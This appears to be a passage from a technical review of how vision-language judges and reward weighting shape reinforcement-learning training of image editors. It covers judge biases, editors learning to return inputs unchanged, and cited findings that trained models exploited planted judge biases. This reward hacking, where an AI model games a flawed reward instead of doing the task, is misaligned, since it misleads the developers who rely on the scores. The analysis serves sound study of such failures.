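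Huang and colleagues also showed the judges pairs of edits made for the same request and had them choose the better one or declare a tie. Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the two edits swapped places, but only 10.5% when it saw the same pair again in the same order. Qwen3-VL-32B, a sixth judge tested separately, reversed 45.5% after a swap and 1.2% on repetition. A judge can therefore give very consistent answers that depend heavily on the order of the edits, which should be irrelevant. Gemini was the steadiest of the five main judges and kept the same preference after about 90% of the swaps.

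One remedy is to accept a winner only if the judge chooses it in both orders. Under this rule, Kimi decided 79% of the pairs instead of 98%, and its accuracy on the pairs it decided rose from 88% to 93%. Qwen3.5-Plus decided only 31% of the pairs and agreed with people on 37% of those, so the rule removed its inconsistent answers without making the rest reliable. Most rewards for editors avoid the problem by scoring one edit at a time. If a reward uses comparisons, randomizing the order turns this bias into noise.

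The judges were also easy to sway with a false claim about what most people preferred. Some prompts stated that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of the two edits. When they named the edit that people had actually rejected, the judges' agreement with people fell by 19.2 to 28.6 percentage points, depending on the judge. When they named the edit people had preferred, agreement rose by 4.2 to 25.5 points.

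No editor can add such a statement to the prompt, but the people who write training prompts can mistakenly include a similar one. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tell the judge in their prompts that the second image is known to have been altered. Every edit in a group gets the same prompt, so the effect would mostly cancel out, unless the statement raises the scores of unchanged copies more than those of real edits.

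### Do the cues change the ranking?

In EditJudgeBias, 34 correlations between judge scores and human ratings changed significantly, and 33 of them fell. A cue that lowered every score equally would not have changed the correlations, so the cues affected some edits more than others, and this uneven bias doesn't cancel out within a group.

Cues tied to the location of the edit lowered agreement most often, in 16 of 45 comparisons, while cues that altered the whole image or its frame did so in 13 of 90. The evidence for individual cues is weaker. Four cues appeared on both benchmarks that had suitable human ratings, and only the red box had a clear effect after Huang and colleagues corrected for selecting the most extreme cue.

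Combining several judges' scores removes some of these biases, but not the ones the judges share. The researchers put the five judges' scores on a common scale and took the median. The effects of the editor's name and the caption disappeared, because the judges disagreed about their direction. The sticker still lowered the median score by 0.45 standard deviations, because all five judges marked it down. Combining repeated answers from a single judge also leaves in place the errors those answers share.

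### Changes that a judge misses

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same score when the edit has changed. In one test of the checkers in EditJudgeBias, Huang and colleagues completely reverted the edited region to the source. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected this in about nine cases out of ten. GPT-4o-mini usually detected blurring but almost never detected the reversion, even though it was given the source, the instruction and both versions of the edit. A judge with this weakness could give a high score to an editor that had done nothing.

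Luo and colleagues report two failures of their own judge, EditScore. In one, the instruction was "Make the man handsome" and the editor slightly smoothed his skin. EditScore reported no visible difference and gave 0 out of 25 for semantic consistency, which made the overall score 0. In the other, the instruction was to remove a radiator and turn a black and white cat brown. The editor removed the radiator but gave the cat severe orange artefacts instead of natural brown fur. EditScore counted both changes as successful and gave 22 out of 25 for semantic consistency. It gave only 5 for perceptual quality, which lowered the overall score to 10.5.

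Both failures reflect wider weaknesses. On pairs of portrait retouches, the 7-billion-parameter EditScore chose the better edit only 28.4% of the time. Many of the errors may be ties, since a judge that can't detect subtle retouching will often give both edits the same score. Averaging four answers raised its accuracy to 56.9%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 72-billion-parameter version did no better, at 50.5% with four answers.

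For edits that combine several changes, averaging raised accuracy from 51.9% to 57.1% for the small version and from 67.5% to 76.6% for the large one, so a larger judge does seem to help. Luo and colleagues blame the limits of the underlying VLM, greater disagreement among people about what makes a portrait better, and too few compound edits in the training data.

These weaknesses could skew what an editor learns. If the judge gives credit for obvious retouching but none for subtle retouching, training rewards overdoing it. If completing half of a compound request earns nearly full marks for execution, learning the harder half adds little reward.

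### Would training exploit a bias?

Huang et al. and Luo et al. measured these biases on fixed images, so their results don't show whether an editor would learn to exploit a particular bias during training.

Experiments with language models suggest what to look for. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended mainly on how often the rewarded pattern appeared before training, and on whether it tended to accompany good answers. They measured the second factor with the conditional advantage

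C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain pattern t

where A* is an answer's advantage under a perfectly accurate checker. Common patterns with a negative C led to collapse, because training rewarded behavior that went with wrong answers. Patterns with a positive C usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct answers. Rare patterns with a negative C mostly died out.

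By this reasoning, the half-finished compound edit is a more likely problem than the watermark. Editors already produce many half-finished edits, and these are better than complete failures, so training could reinforce them early on. But the result behind this reasoning comes from arithmetic answers checked as right or wrong, and none of these studies tested whether it holds for graded image scores.

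A low error rate does little to protect training. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted answers that were slightly wrong in either direction. When they changed it to accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the final results were worse, probably because the remaining mistakes all pushed the model the same way.

Models in training don't always exploit the biases of language-model judges either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. The models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. The survey also warns that tests on fixed outputs may underestimate how often a model in training will trigger a judge's errors. For images, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026)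 lists high-contrast artefacts among the surface features that training can amplify because they correlate with high scores. EditJudgeBias includes added contrast only as part of the warm sharpening filter, at a single strength, but an editor in training can try many other strengths.

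## What do the criterion weights do to the training signal?

Even an unbiased judge can train an editor to return photographs unchanged. Suppose the judge correctly gives an unchanged photograph no points for execution and full points for consistency. The weights then determine whether that photograph scores higher than a real attempt at the edit.

### When copying pays

Let e be the execution score and c the consistency score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights w_e and w_c that add up to 1. The weighted sum is

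R = w_e · e + w_c · c

The weights determine how much a gain in one criterion offsets a loss in the other. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in execution offsets a loss of 0.1 in consistency, so the reward stays the same. With weights of 0.6 for execution and 0.4 for consistency, the same gain offsets a loss of 0.15.

A copy has e = 0 and c = 1, so its reward is w_c. It beats an edit whenever w_c is greater than w_e · e + w_c · c, or

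w_e · e < w_c · (1 − c)

An edit outscores copying the input unchanged when it gains more for making the requested change than it loses for altering the rest of the picture. Suppose an edit turns only half of a car red and makes several unwanted changes to the street, so it scores e = 0.5 for the change and c = 0.4 for preserving the rest. With equal weights, its total is 0.45, below the 0.50 for copying. With weights of 0.6 on e and 0.4 on c, its total is 0.46, above the 0.40 for copying.

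The new weights reverse the result for this edit but not for every poor edit. After rescaling, the five grades that Zhao and colleagues' judge can give become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Excluding the copy's own pair, there are 24 possible pairs of execution and preservation grades. With equal weights, 10 of them score higher than the copy, 4 score the same and 10 score lower. With weights of 0.6 for execution and 0.4 for preservation, 15 score higher, 1 scores the same and 8 score lower. An edit with an execution grade of 2 would always outscore the copy, however much it damaged the rest of the picture, only if w_e were above 0.8, which would leave little reward for preservation.

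A capable editor usually gets a higher reward for making the edit than for copying the source image. An edit that scores 0.8 on both criteria gets a reward of 0.8 under any weights, while a copy gets only 0.5 with equal weights. The inequality explains why copying can be rewarded more on requests that the editor handles badly, but it can't fully explain why Zhao and colleagues' equal weights led a strong editor to return its source images almost unchanged. The way training compares edits within a group may be part of the reason.

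### Execution as a gate

Zhao and colleagues replaced the sum with a gated reward, which they call Consistency-Modulated Execution:

R = e · (0.6 + 0.4c) = 0.6e + 0.4ec

This reward is lower than the 0.6/0.4 sum by 0.4c(1 − e). An edit gets credit for consistency only to the extent that it carries out the request, so an unchanged copy of the input image gets none.

| Result | e | c | Sum, 0.5/0.5 | Sum, 0.6/0.4 | Gated |
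|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source returned unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half-done edit, some damage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Half-done edit, all else preserved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Full edit, nothing preserved | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The partial derivatives give the value of a small improvement in each criterion:

∂R/∂e = 0.6 + 0.4c

∂R/∂c = 0.4e

For a copy, the derivatives with respect to execution and consistency are 1 and 0, so the reward for more execution is at its highest and there is no reward for more consistency. The consistency derivative rises as execution improves, to a maximum of 0.4. The ratio of the execution derivative to the consistency derivative equals 1.5, the fixed ratio in the 0.6/0.4 sum, only at full execution with nothing preserved. Everywhere else, the gate favours execution more strongly than the sum does.

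This creates the opposite risk, over-editing. In the last two rows of the table, the gate gives 0.60 to a full edit that preserves nothing and 0.50 to a half-done edit that preserves everything else. Both weighted sums score the half-done edit higher. Many users who ask for a car to be made red would presumably prefer a partly red car on their own street to a fully red one on a different street.

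The weights inside the bracket control this risk. If the reward is e · (a + (1 − a)c), a full edit that preserves nothing earns a, so any a below 0.5 would score it lower than the half-done edit. Zhao and colleagues use a smaller a in their reward for text-to-image generation, which multiplies instruction following by (0.4 + 0.6 × quality). They introduced it because a model trained on instruction following alone had learned to answer short prompts with only a black shadow of the requested object. Under the new reward, a shadow with a quality score of 0 can earn at most 0.4.

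Other papers use similar gates. *RePlan* (Qu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner, a VLM that marks regions of the picture and writes a hint for each one. A separate editor then carries out the hints. The reward is T + E + E·C plus a small reward for correct formatting, where T scores whether the edit hit the right target, E whether it had the right effect, and C whether the rest of the picture stayed consistent. E + E·C equals 2E · (0.5 + 0.5C), which is a gate that gives equal weight to a fixed part and to consistency. *WeLM-Image* (2026) multiplies consistency and visual quality by prompt following, to prevent high scores on those two from making up for a failed edit.

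A gate also works only if execution scores start at zero. On the raw scale from 1 to 5, Zhao and colleagues' formula would give an unchanged copy of the input 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 5) = 2.6. An edit with grades of 2 for execution and 1 for consistency would get only 2.0. After rescaling to a range of 0 to 1, the copy gets 0 and the edit 0.15. Rescaling doesn't help if the judge doesn't detect that the image is unchanged. If it gives the copy 0.5 for execution, the gated reward is also 0.5, which is more than the damaged half-done edit gets.

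### Weight times spread

Training compares edits within a group, so a criterion affects the training signal only if its scores differ within that group. In this invented group, execution has the larger weight, but consistency largely determines the ranking.

| Edit | e | c | Sum, 0.6/0.4 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.528 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.432 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.396 |
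| D | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.324 |

The standard deviation is 0.05 for execution and 0.3 for consistency. Multiplying each by its criterion's weight gives the criterion's effective weight in the group, which is 0.03 for execution and 0.12 for consistency. Consistency therefore has four times the influence of execution. Group normalisation doesn't change this ratio, because it divides all the rewards by the same standard deviation. For the two criteria to have equal influence here, execution would need a weight of about 0.86.

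The same reasoning works approximately for a gated reward if we replace the weights with the partial derivatives at the group's average scores. These derivatives are 0.84 for execution and 0.2 for consistency, which gives effective weights of 0.042 and 0.06. Consistency still has more influence, but by a much smaller margin, and edits B and C are closer together.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a general formula for the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage A. With the weights written out, it is

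Corr(r_k, A) = (w_k σ_k + Σ w_j ρ_kj σ_j) / σ_R

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of criterion k, ρ_kj is its correlation with criterion j, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the total reward. The sum runs over every criterion j other than k. In the group above, execution and consistency are uncorrelated, so the formula gives 0.24 for execution and 0.97 for consistency.

Correlation between the criteria can change these figures considerably. Execution and consistency pull against each other, so they are often negatively correlated. With the same spreads and weights but ρ = −0.5, the numerator for execution is 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.12 = −0.03, and its correlation with the advantage is −0.28. Edits with better execution then have lower rewards on average, although execution has the larger weight. With ρ = +0.5, the correlation is 0.65, because rewarding consistency also rewards execution. For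 two criteria, the reward favours execution only if

w_e σ_e > −ρ · w_c σ_c

If every gain in execution comes with a proportional loss in consistency, ρ is −1. The criterion with the larger effective weight then determines which edits get a higher reward, and the other criterion gets worse as the reward rises.

Some of a criterion's spread is noise. If a judge scores consistency erratically, its scores will have a larger standard deviation and so more influence on each update, without adding information. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a simple task of choosing among 50 options. Three rewards had the same underlying average for each option, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. One of the three also had part of the noisiest reward subtracted from it. Ordinary GRPO failed to learn the two less variable rewards or learned them slowly.

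They also trained language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In the training run they plot, the readability scores varied more. For a Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model rewrote the sentence in easy English, with no Japanese characters, and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate GPT judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

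To fix this, they divide each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them, which raised the Llama model's win rate to 68.8%. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately this way, then applies the weights and normalises again over the whole batch. The chosen weights then control the effective weights more directly, although correlations still affect the result.

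Separate normalisation also preserves the difference between passing one criterion and passing both, which ordinary GRPO can discard. Suppose a group contains two edits, judged on two yes-or-no criteria. One edit fails both, and the other passes one or both. Ordinary GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the better edit has an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one criterion or both. With separate normalisation, its advantage before the batch step is 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both.

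For image judges, this remedy divides each criterion's scores by their own standard deviation, which can be small. Consistency scores that differ only by noise can then have as much influence as real differences in execution. Giving execution a larger weight would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Why the easier criterion can win

Zhao and colleagues infer from the editor's learned behavior that it copies because consistency is "significantly easier" to maximize than execution. This makes sense because an editor can become more consistent on every request by changing less, whereas to improve at execution it has to learn separately how to recolor a car, remove a person or move a chair.

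Suppose one round of training could raise average consistency by 0.10 or average execution by 0.02. With a weight of 0.4 on consistency and 0.6 on execution, the consistency gain adds 0.04 to the reward and the execution gain adds 0.012. If the weights sum to 1, execution would need a weight above 0.83 for its gain to add more.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect in language models that solved math problems. The models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. One model reached nearly the maximum length score in about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped at first.

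They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and several weights for length. On AIME, a set of competition problems, reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. A moderate change in weights may therefore have very little effect if one criterion is much easier than the other.

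Liu and colleagues got better results with a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their separate normalisation, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before training. With the gate in place, long answers became steadily more common as the length weight was lowered, so the weights allowed finer adjustment. These results come from text, where correctness and length were checked exactly, and an image judge's scores are much less certain.

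Easy requests and group normalisation together could explain why a strong editor drifts into copying. Suppose there are ten groups of edits, and the reward weights consistency and success at the request equally. In nine groups, every edit carries out the request perfectly, but half score 1 for consistency and half score 0.75. In the tenth, all edits have the same consistency score, but only half succeed at the request. The reward gap between the two halves is 0.125 in each easy group and 0.5 in the hard one. Normalisation scales every group to the same spread, so all ten gaps count equally. Nine groups then push the editor toward changing less, and only one pushes it toward making the requested change.

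If the editor starts making smaller changes in all its attempts, their execution scores fall together. Comparing attempts within a group can't detect this drop, but small differences in consistency still affect training. The average reward could then fall even though the editor is moving toward the higher-scoring edits in each group. This explanation is a conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues didn't test it separately. A training team could check it by logging both the average execution score and its spread within each group.

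*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes adjusting the weights during training according to how saturated each objective is. For an image editor, such a rule would also have to distinguish a criterion the editor has mastered from one on which all its attempts are equally bad.

### Compromises that no weights can select

Even with perfect scores and unlimited training, a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose that for a difficult request the editor can produce only three results: a copy (e = 0, c = 1), the damaged half-done edit (e = 0.5, c = 0.4), or a full redraw that preserves nothing (e = 1, c = 0). With execution weight w, their rewards are

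- Copy: 1 − w
- Half-done edit: 0.4 + 0.1w
- Full redraw: w

The half-done edit scores higher than the copy only if w, the weight on execution, is above 0.545, and higher than the redraw only if w is below 0.444. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so as w rises, the highest-scoring result changes directly from the copy to the redraw.

On a graph of consistency against execution, the half-done edit lies below the straight line joining the copy and the redraw, so the achievable trade-off curve bends inward. If the half-done edit had a consistency score of 0.6, it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.444 and 0.545 would give it the highest weighted score.

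The half-done edit is still Pareto optimal among these three results, because neither of the others is better on one criterion without being worse on the other. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such a point unsupported if no weighted sum can select it. The standard reference for this limit in optimisation research is *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* by Das and Dennis (1997). According to *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023), a weighted sum of two criteria can reach a point only if a straight line through it has all the achievable results on one side. If the whole curve of Pareto optimal results bends inward, weighted sums find only its ends (*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, 2024).

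Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, show that combining objectives into one number also has fundamental limits in reinforcement learning. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies if each policy must always take the same action in the same situation. They cite earlier work showing that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose actions at random, but note that the weights may then give poor control over which one training finds.

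An image editor starts from random noise, so its output can vary for the same request. If it copied the source half the time and redrew the picture the other half, its scores would average 0.5 for execution and 0.5 for consistency, which is better than always producing the half-done edit. But each user would get either an untouched photograph or a completely different one.

The gate gives a different result here because it multiplies the scores for each image before averaging. The random editor earns 0 for half its images and 0.6 for the others, an average of 0.30, which is less than the half-done edit's 0.38. Under a weighted sum, the random editor earns 0.50 and the half-done edit always earns less. However, an editor that redraws every picture earns 0.60 under Zhao and colleagues' gate, so the half-done edit still doesn't earn the most in this example. For it to do so, a in the general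 form e · (a + (1 − a)c) would have to be below about 0.29.

The shape of the trade-off curve probably varies with the request. An editor can recolor a car without changing the street, so it can score well on both criteria, and a wide range of weights will give the same good edit the highest reward. Changing a person's pose involves redrawing clothes, shadows and whatever was behind the person. Gaining on one criterion may then mean losing much more on the other, and weights that work for recoloring may lead the editor to copy the input or over-edit.

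### Weights in published systems

Published systems differ in what they score and in what they train, so their weights are not directly comparable. *UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Amateur-Friendly Conversational Image Editing Agent via Three Stages of Multitask Alignment* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) use automatic measures of image similarity instead of a VLM judge. The latter's system, IEA, adjusts photographs with 16 settings such as exposure and saturation. *EditThinker* (2025) trains a VLM that guides an editor through several rounds, and *ReasonEdit* (2026) trains a model that evaluates edits.

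| System | What it trains | Reward | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first design | Editor | 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency | None beyond simplicity |
| Zhao and colleagues, final design | Editor | Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency) | Makes execution necessary for a high reward |
| *RePlan*, by Qu and colleagues | Planner | Target + effect + effect × consistency + small weight × format | Prevents high consistency from making no edits |
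| *WeLM-Image* | Image generator and editor | Prompt following as a multiplier on consistency and quality | Prevents other scores from making up for a failed edit |
| *EditScore*, by Luo and colleagues | Editor | √(semantic consistency × perceptual quality), no explicit weights | Gives a balanced signal |
| *UniRL-Zero*, by Wang and colleagues | Editor | λ₁ × instruction match + λ₂ × cycle consistency + λ₃ × quality, values not given | None |
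| IEA, by Zhu and colleagues | Agent that adjusts photo settings | 0.7 × likeness to an expert's edit + 0.3 × usefulness of the settings | None |
| *EditThinker* | VLM that guides an editor | 0.50 × format + 0.10 × critic + 0.40 × edit | Balances quality against the number of rounds |
| *ReasonEdit* | Evaluator of edits | 0.3 × logic + 0.4 × accuracy + 0.3 × usefulness | Accuracy is a prerequisite, and VLMs are better at the other two |

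*UniRL-Zero* does not report the λ values that weight its three reward terms, so readers cannot calculate how well an edit has to follow the instruction to get a higher reward than an unchanged copy of the source. A copy can score well on the other two terms. The cycle-consistency term compares the source with the result of editing it and then following a reverse instruction, so a model that ignores both instructions gets a perfect match. A copy of a good photograph also scores well on quality.

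IEA's likeness reward measures how much closer an edit is to an expert's version than the original photograph was. An unedited photograph scores 0, and an edit that makes the match worse scores below 0. Before reinforcement learning, the system's average likeness score was −0.219, so by this measure its edits were, on average, worse than no edit. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.027, barely better than no edit, and a final round of supervised training raised it to 0.149. The likeness score ranges from −1 to 1 and the usefulness score only from 0 to 1, so the nominal 0.7/0.3 split may understate the influence of likeness.

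*ReasonEdit* comes closest to considering ease of improvement, since it gives extra weight to the quality that is hardest for VLMs. *Edit-R2* keeps a measure of similarity to the source in its reward because training with it produced fewer blurry and noisy images. Setting the consistency weight to zero would prevent copying but could make these flaws more common. In *MT-EditFlow*, Huang and colleagues add execution and consistency but note that editors that prioritise visual quality often preserve the original poorly.

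*EditThinker* is unusual in reporting results for several sets of weights. Its chosen weights of 0.50 for format, 0.10 for the critic and 0.40 for the edit scored 7.02 on GEdit-Bench and 4.07 on ImgEdit. Changing them to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60 lowered the scores to 6.70 and 3.84, even though the edit had more weight. Moving the critic's weight to the edit instead (0.50, 0 and 0.50) gave 6.95 and 4.15 but increased the average number of rounds on GEdit-Bench from 2.19 to 3.93.

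## What happened when the weights were changed and the rest was held fixed?

Zhao and colleagues trained the editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with three rewards. The judge was FIRM-Edit-8B each time, and only the rule for combining its execution and consistency scores changed. They generated 16 edits per request, trained for 150 steps, and tested the trained editors on GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit.

| Reward | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit |
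|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 × execution + 0.4 × consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

(Their table also includes the 4.06 run discussed earlier, which used a different judge.)

With equal weights, the editor learned to return pictures almost identical to the source. Its overall score on GEdit-Bench fell to 1.06, far below the 3.68 that the same paper reports for InstructPix2Pix, a much older editor. Moving a tenth of the weight from consistency to execution, which made the weights 0.4 and 0.6, recovered 84% of the loss. Zhao and colleagues write that this "slightly mitigated the problem", which understates the recovery, but the editor still scored a full point lower than before training. The gated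 reward uses the same two constants and was the only one of the three that improved the editor, though its gain of 0.30 was small compared with the losses under the other two.

The judge seems to have scored the copies correctly. Zhao and colleagues report that execution scores dropped while consistency scores became perfect, as they should for an unchanged picture. They also report that only the gated reward rose steadily during training. This is consistent with copying, which lowers a capable editor's average reward, although comparisons within each group could still push the editor toward it. Zhao and colleagues call the result reward hacking, but if the total reward didn't rise, the editor is better described as following a misleading training signal than as exploiting the reward.

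### Why perceptual quality rose

The editor that copies its input unchanged has the highest perceptual quality score in the paper. VIEScore's grader receives only the edited image for this score, so it can't detect that nothing has changed. Any real edit also risks adding flaws that an untouched photograph doesn't have.

VIEScore combines the scores for each image before averaging, as *SketchAssist* (2025) also describes, so the published averages show roughly how often the editor failed. If every image had scored 0.94 for semantic consistency and 8.71 for perceptual quality, the overall score would have been √(0.94 × 8.71), or 2.86. The actual overall score was 1.06, so the semantic scores must have been very uneven, with many zeros and a few high scores.

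If perceptual quality was about the same for every image, the share of images with a semantic score of zero can be at most

1 − O² / (SC × PQ)

where O, SC and PQ are the published averages. The share reaches this limit if all the other images have the same semantic score. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there is also a lower limit, which applies when every other image scores either 1 or 10.

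| Reward | Estimated share of images with a semantic score of 0 |
|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 4–11% |
| Equal weights | 82–86% |
| 0.6/0.4 sum | 16–24% |
| Gated | 1–9% |

With equal weights, the editor failed completely on more than four in five requests. These figures are estimates because perceptual quality varies between images, but that variation is too small to explain the differences between the rows.

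The copying problem looks less severe on ImgEdit. An unchanged copy should get 1 out of 5 because of the cap on the other scores. If the failures all scored 1 and the remaining edits kept the original average of 4.35, an average of 2.17 would mean that 65% had failed. Either the editor still attempted more of ImgEdit's requests, or the grader gave some copies more than 1. The copying editor also scores higher than InstructPix2Pix on ImgEdit, at 2.17 against 1.88, but far lower on GEdit-Bench. This may be because VIEScore-style prompts, such as the one in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025), warn the grader about identical images.

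VIEScore's use of the lower sub-score strongly affects these scores. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) uses similar sub-scores in its own benchmark but averages them. If they were averaged here, a copy with 0 for success and 10 for over-editing would get 5 for semantic consistency. With a perceptual quality of 8.71, its overall score would be 6.6, slightly higher than the GEdit-Bench score of the editor trained with the 0.6/0.4 sum, even though that editor carried out most of its requests.

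### Two accounts of the 0.6/0.4 run

Zhao and colleagues explain the 0.6/0.4 result in two ways. In the main text, they say that the new weights didn't fundamentally prevent the copying shortcut, which implies too little editing. In the appendix, they say that execution partly improved but that the results were then not consistent enough, which implies too much editing.

The estimated share of zeros supports the first explanation. An editor that had become careless about the background would more often get a 4 or a 5 for over-editing than a 0, so its average would fall without many zeros. But the share of zeros rose from 4–11% to 16–24%. If it was 24%, the other edits would average 8.9 for semantic consistency, close to the 9.2 that the same calculation gives for the original editor, which suggests that over-editing was not widespread. The ImgEdit score is also consistent with the first explanation,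 because it is what would result if 19% of the edits fell to 1 and the rest stayed as good as before.

The open editor *VIBE* (2026) has a similar overall score of 6.81, with a semantic score of 7.91 and a perceptual quality score of 6.33. By the same formula, at most 7% of its images scored zero. It follows instructions more reliably but produces images of lower perceptual quality, a difference the overall score does not reflect.

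As evidence for the second explanation, Zhao and colleagues plot consistency and execution separately during training and describe the curves as an undesirable trade-off. But an editor that copies has nearly perfect consistency, so consistency will drop whenever the editor resumes editing. It would have to fall below the untrained editor's level to show neglect. Both explanations could also hold for different requests, because a weighted sum can favour a copy for one request and a complete redraw for another. Separate averages for editing success and over-editing would resolve this question, but the paper gives only the combined score.

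### How far the result can be trusted

Zhao and colleagues report one result for each reward, with no repeated runs and no human ratings of the trained editors. GPT models graded both benchmarks, and such grades agree only moderately with people's. In *The Promise of RL for Autoregressive Image Editing*, VIEScore with GPT-4o-mini as the grader correlated with human ratings at 0.43 overall and 0.53 for its semantic part. Chance and grading error are unlikely to explain a fall from 8.15 to 0.94. The gated reward's 0.30 gain over the original editor is less certain, especially because the original editor's scores may come from *UniWorld-V2* instead of a new test.

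It is also unclear where the tipping point lies. Copying became dominant at an execution weight of 0.5 and was much less common at 0.6, but there are no results for other weights. Near a tipping point, two runs with the same weights could end very differently. The 0.6/0.4 editor may also have been drifting toward copying more slowly and been only partway there at step 150. Testing it at several points in a longer run would show whether the weights prevented the collapse or only delayed it.

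The evidence is strongest for the gate. The gated reward and the 0.6/0.4 sum use the same editor, judge and two constants, and differ only in whether the consistency term is multiplied by the execution score. Adding this multiplication raised the overall score from 6.51 to 7.84. It is still unclear whether the gate works as well with a weaker editor, which would have fewer successful edits to learn from, or with a judge that gives unedited copies of the input image credit for execution.

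### Copying without a judge's mistake

When training goes wrong, it helps to consider how a perfect judge would have scored the bad output with the same rubric. If a perfect judge would have given it a low reward, the real judge made an error. If a perfect judge would have given it a high reward because no criterion covers the flaw, the rubric is missing a criterion. If a criterion covers the flaw but the bad output would still outscore a better edit, the fault is in the weights or in how the scores are combined.

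The copying in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is a failure of the combination rule, because even a perfect judge would have given an unchanged picture no points for execution and full points for consistency. FIRM-Edit-8B is a weak judge of consistency, and its errors may have made the copying worse, but training with the same judge produced a good editor once execution became a gate.

In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) describe a case of copying in which the reward had no criterion for execution. They trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to place a product, such as a bottle with a printed label, in a new advertising scene without changing the product. After a round of supervised training, they ran reinforcement learning with different rewards and kept the other settings the same. One reward used an image encoder to measure the similarity between cutouts of the product from the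 original and edited images. The other, called Cyclic Consistency, had a VLM describe the product in the edited image and compared this caption with the original product description. They combined the caption reward with a reward for the accuracy of the printed text.

| | Original editor | Visual similarity | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in printed text (lower is better) | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
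| Visual similarity of the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Product consistency | 8.46 | 9.09 | 8.89 |
| Text fidelity | 7.60 | 9.21 | 8.89 |
| Aesthetics and instruction following | 8.25 | 5.39 | 8.34 |
| Overall | 8.10 | 7.90 | 8.71 |

Training with the visual-similarity reward made the editor reproduce its input. This editor looked like the best of the three on the automatic measures in this comparison, and GPT-5.1, which gave the last four scores, also rated it highest for product consistency and text fidelity. Only the rating that covered instruction following revealed the problem. The overall score fell by just 0.20 because it is the plain average of the three ratings above it, two of which concern preservation. So an evaluation that gives preservation most of the weight can miss this failure, just as a reward with that weighting can.

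The caption reward doesn't measure execution either, yet it didn't lead to copying, probably because a good edit doesn't lower this reward. Moving a bottle from a white background to a bathroom shelf changes the light on the glass, which reduces visual similarity to the original, but a caption of the bottle can stay the same. With a visual similarity reward, almost every real edit scores a little lower than a copy, so training can push the editor toward copying.

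Rewarding preservation alone doesn't always make an editor obviously copy its input. When Li and colleagues used preservation scores as the reward, returning the image unchanged would have been the safest way to score high, but in their examples the trained editor still carries out the requests. Its edits may have become more conservative without this showing in the published scores. It may also have had little room to raise its score by changing less, because its preservation score on GEdit-Bench was already high before training.

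### Drifting away from the source

In the UniWorld team's run with a 3B judge, the editor failed in the opposite way, by straying from the source image. The team trained for the same number of steps with each size of judge, but it shows the drift only in example pictures and gives no benchmark score for the 3B run. *UniWorld-V2* is also inconsistent about the 7B judge. It says this judge eased the problem but later lists it among the judges that "exhibit reward hacking". The editor trained with the 7B judge still improved on GEdit-Bench, so any hacking can't have done much harm on that benchmark.

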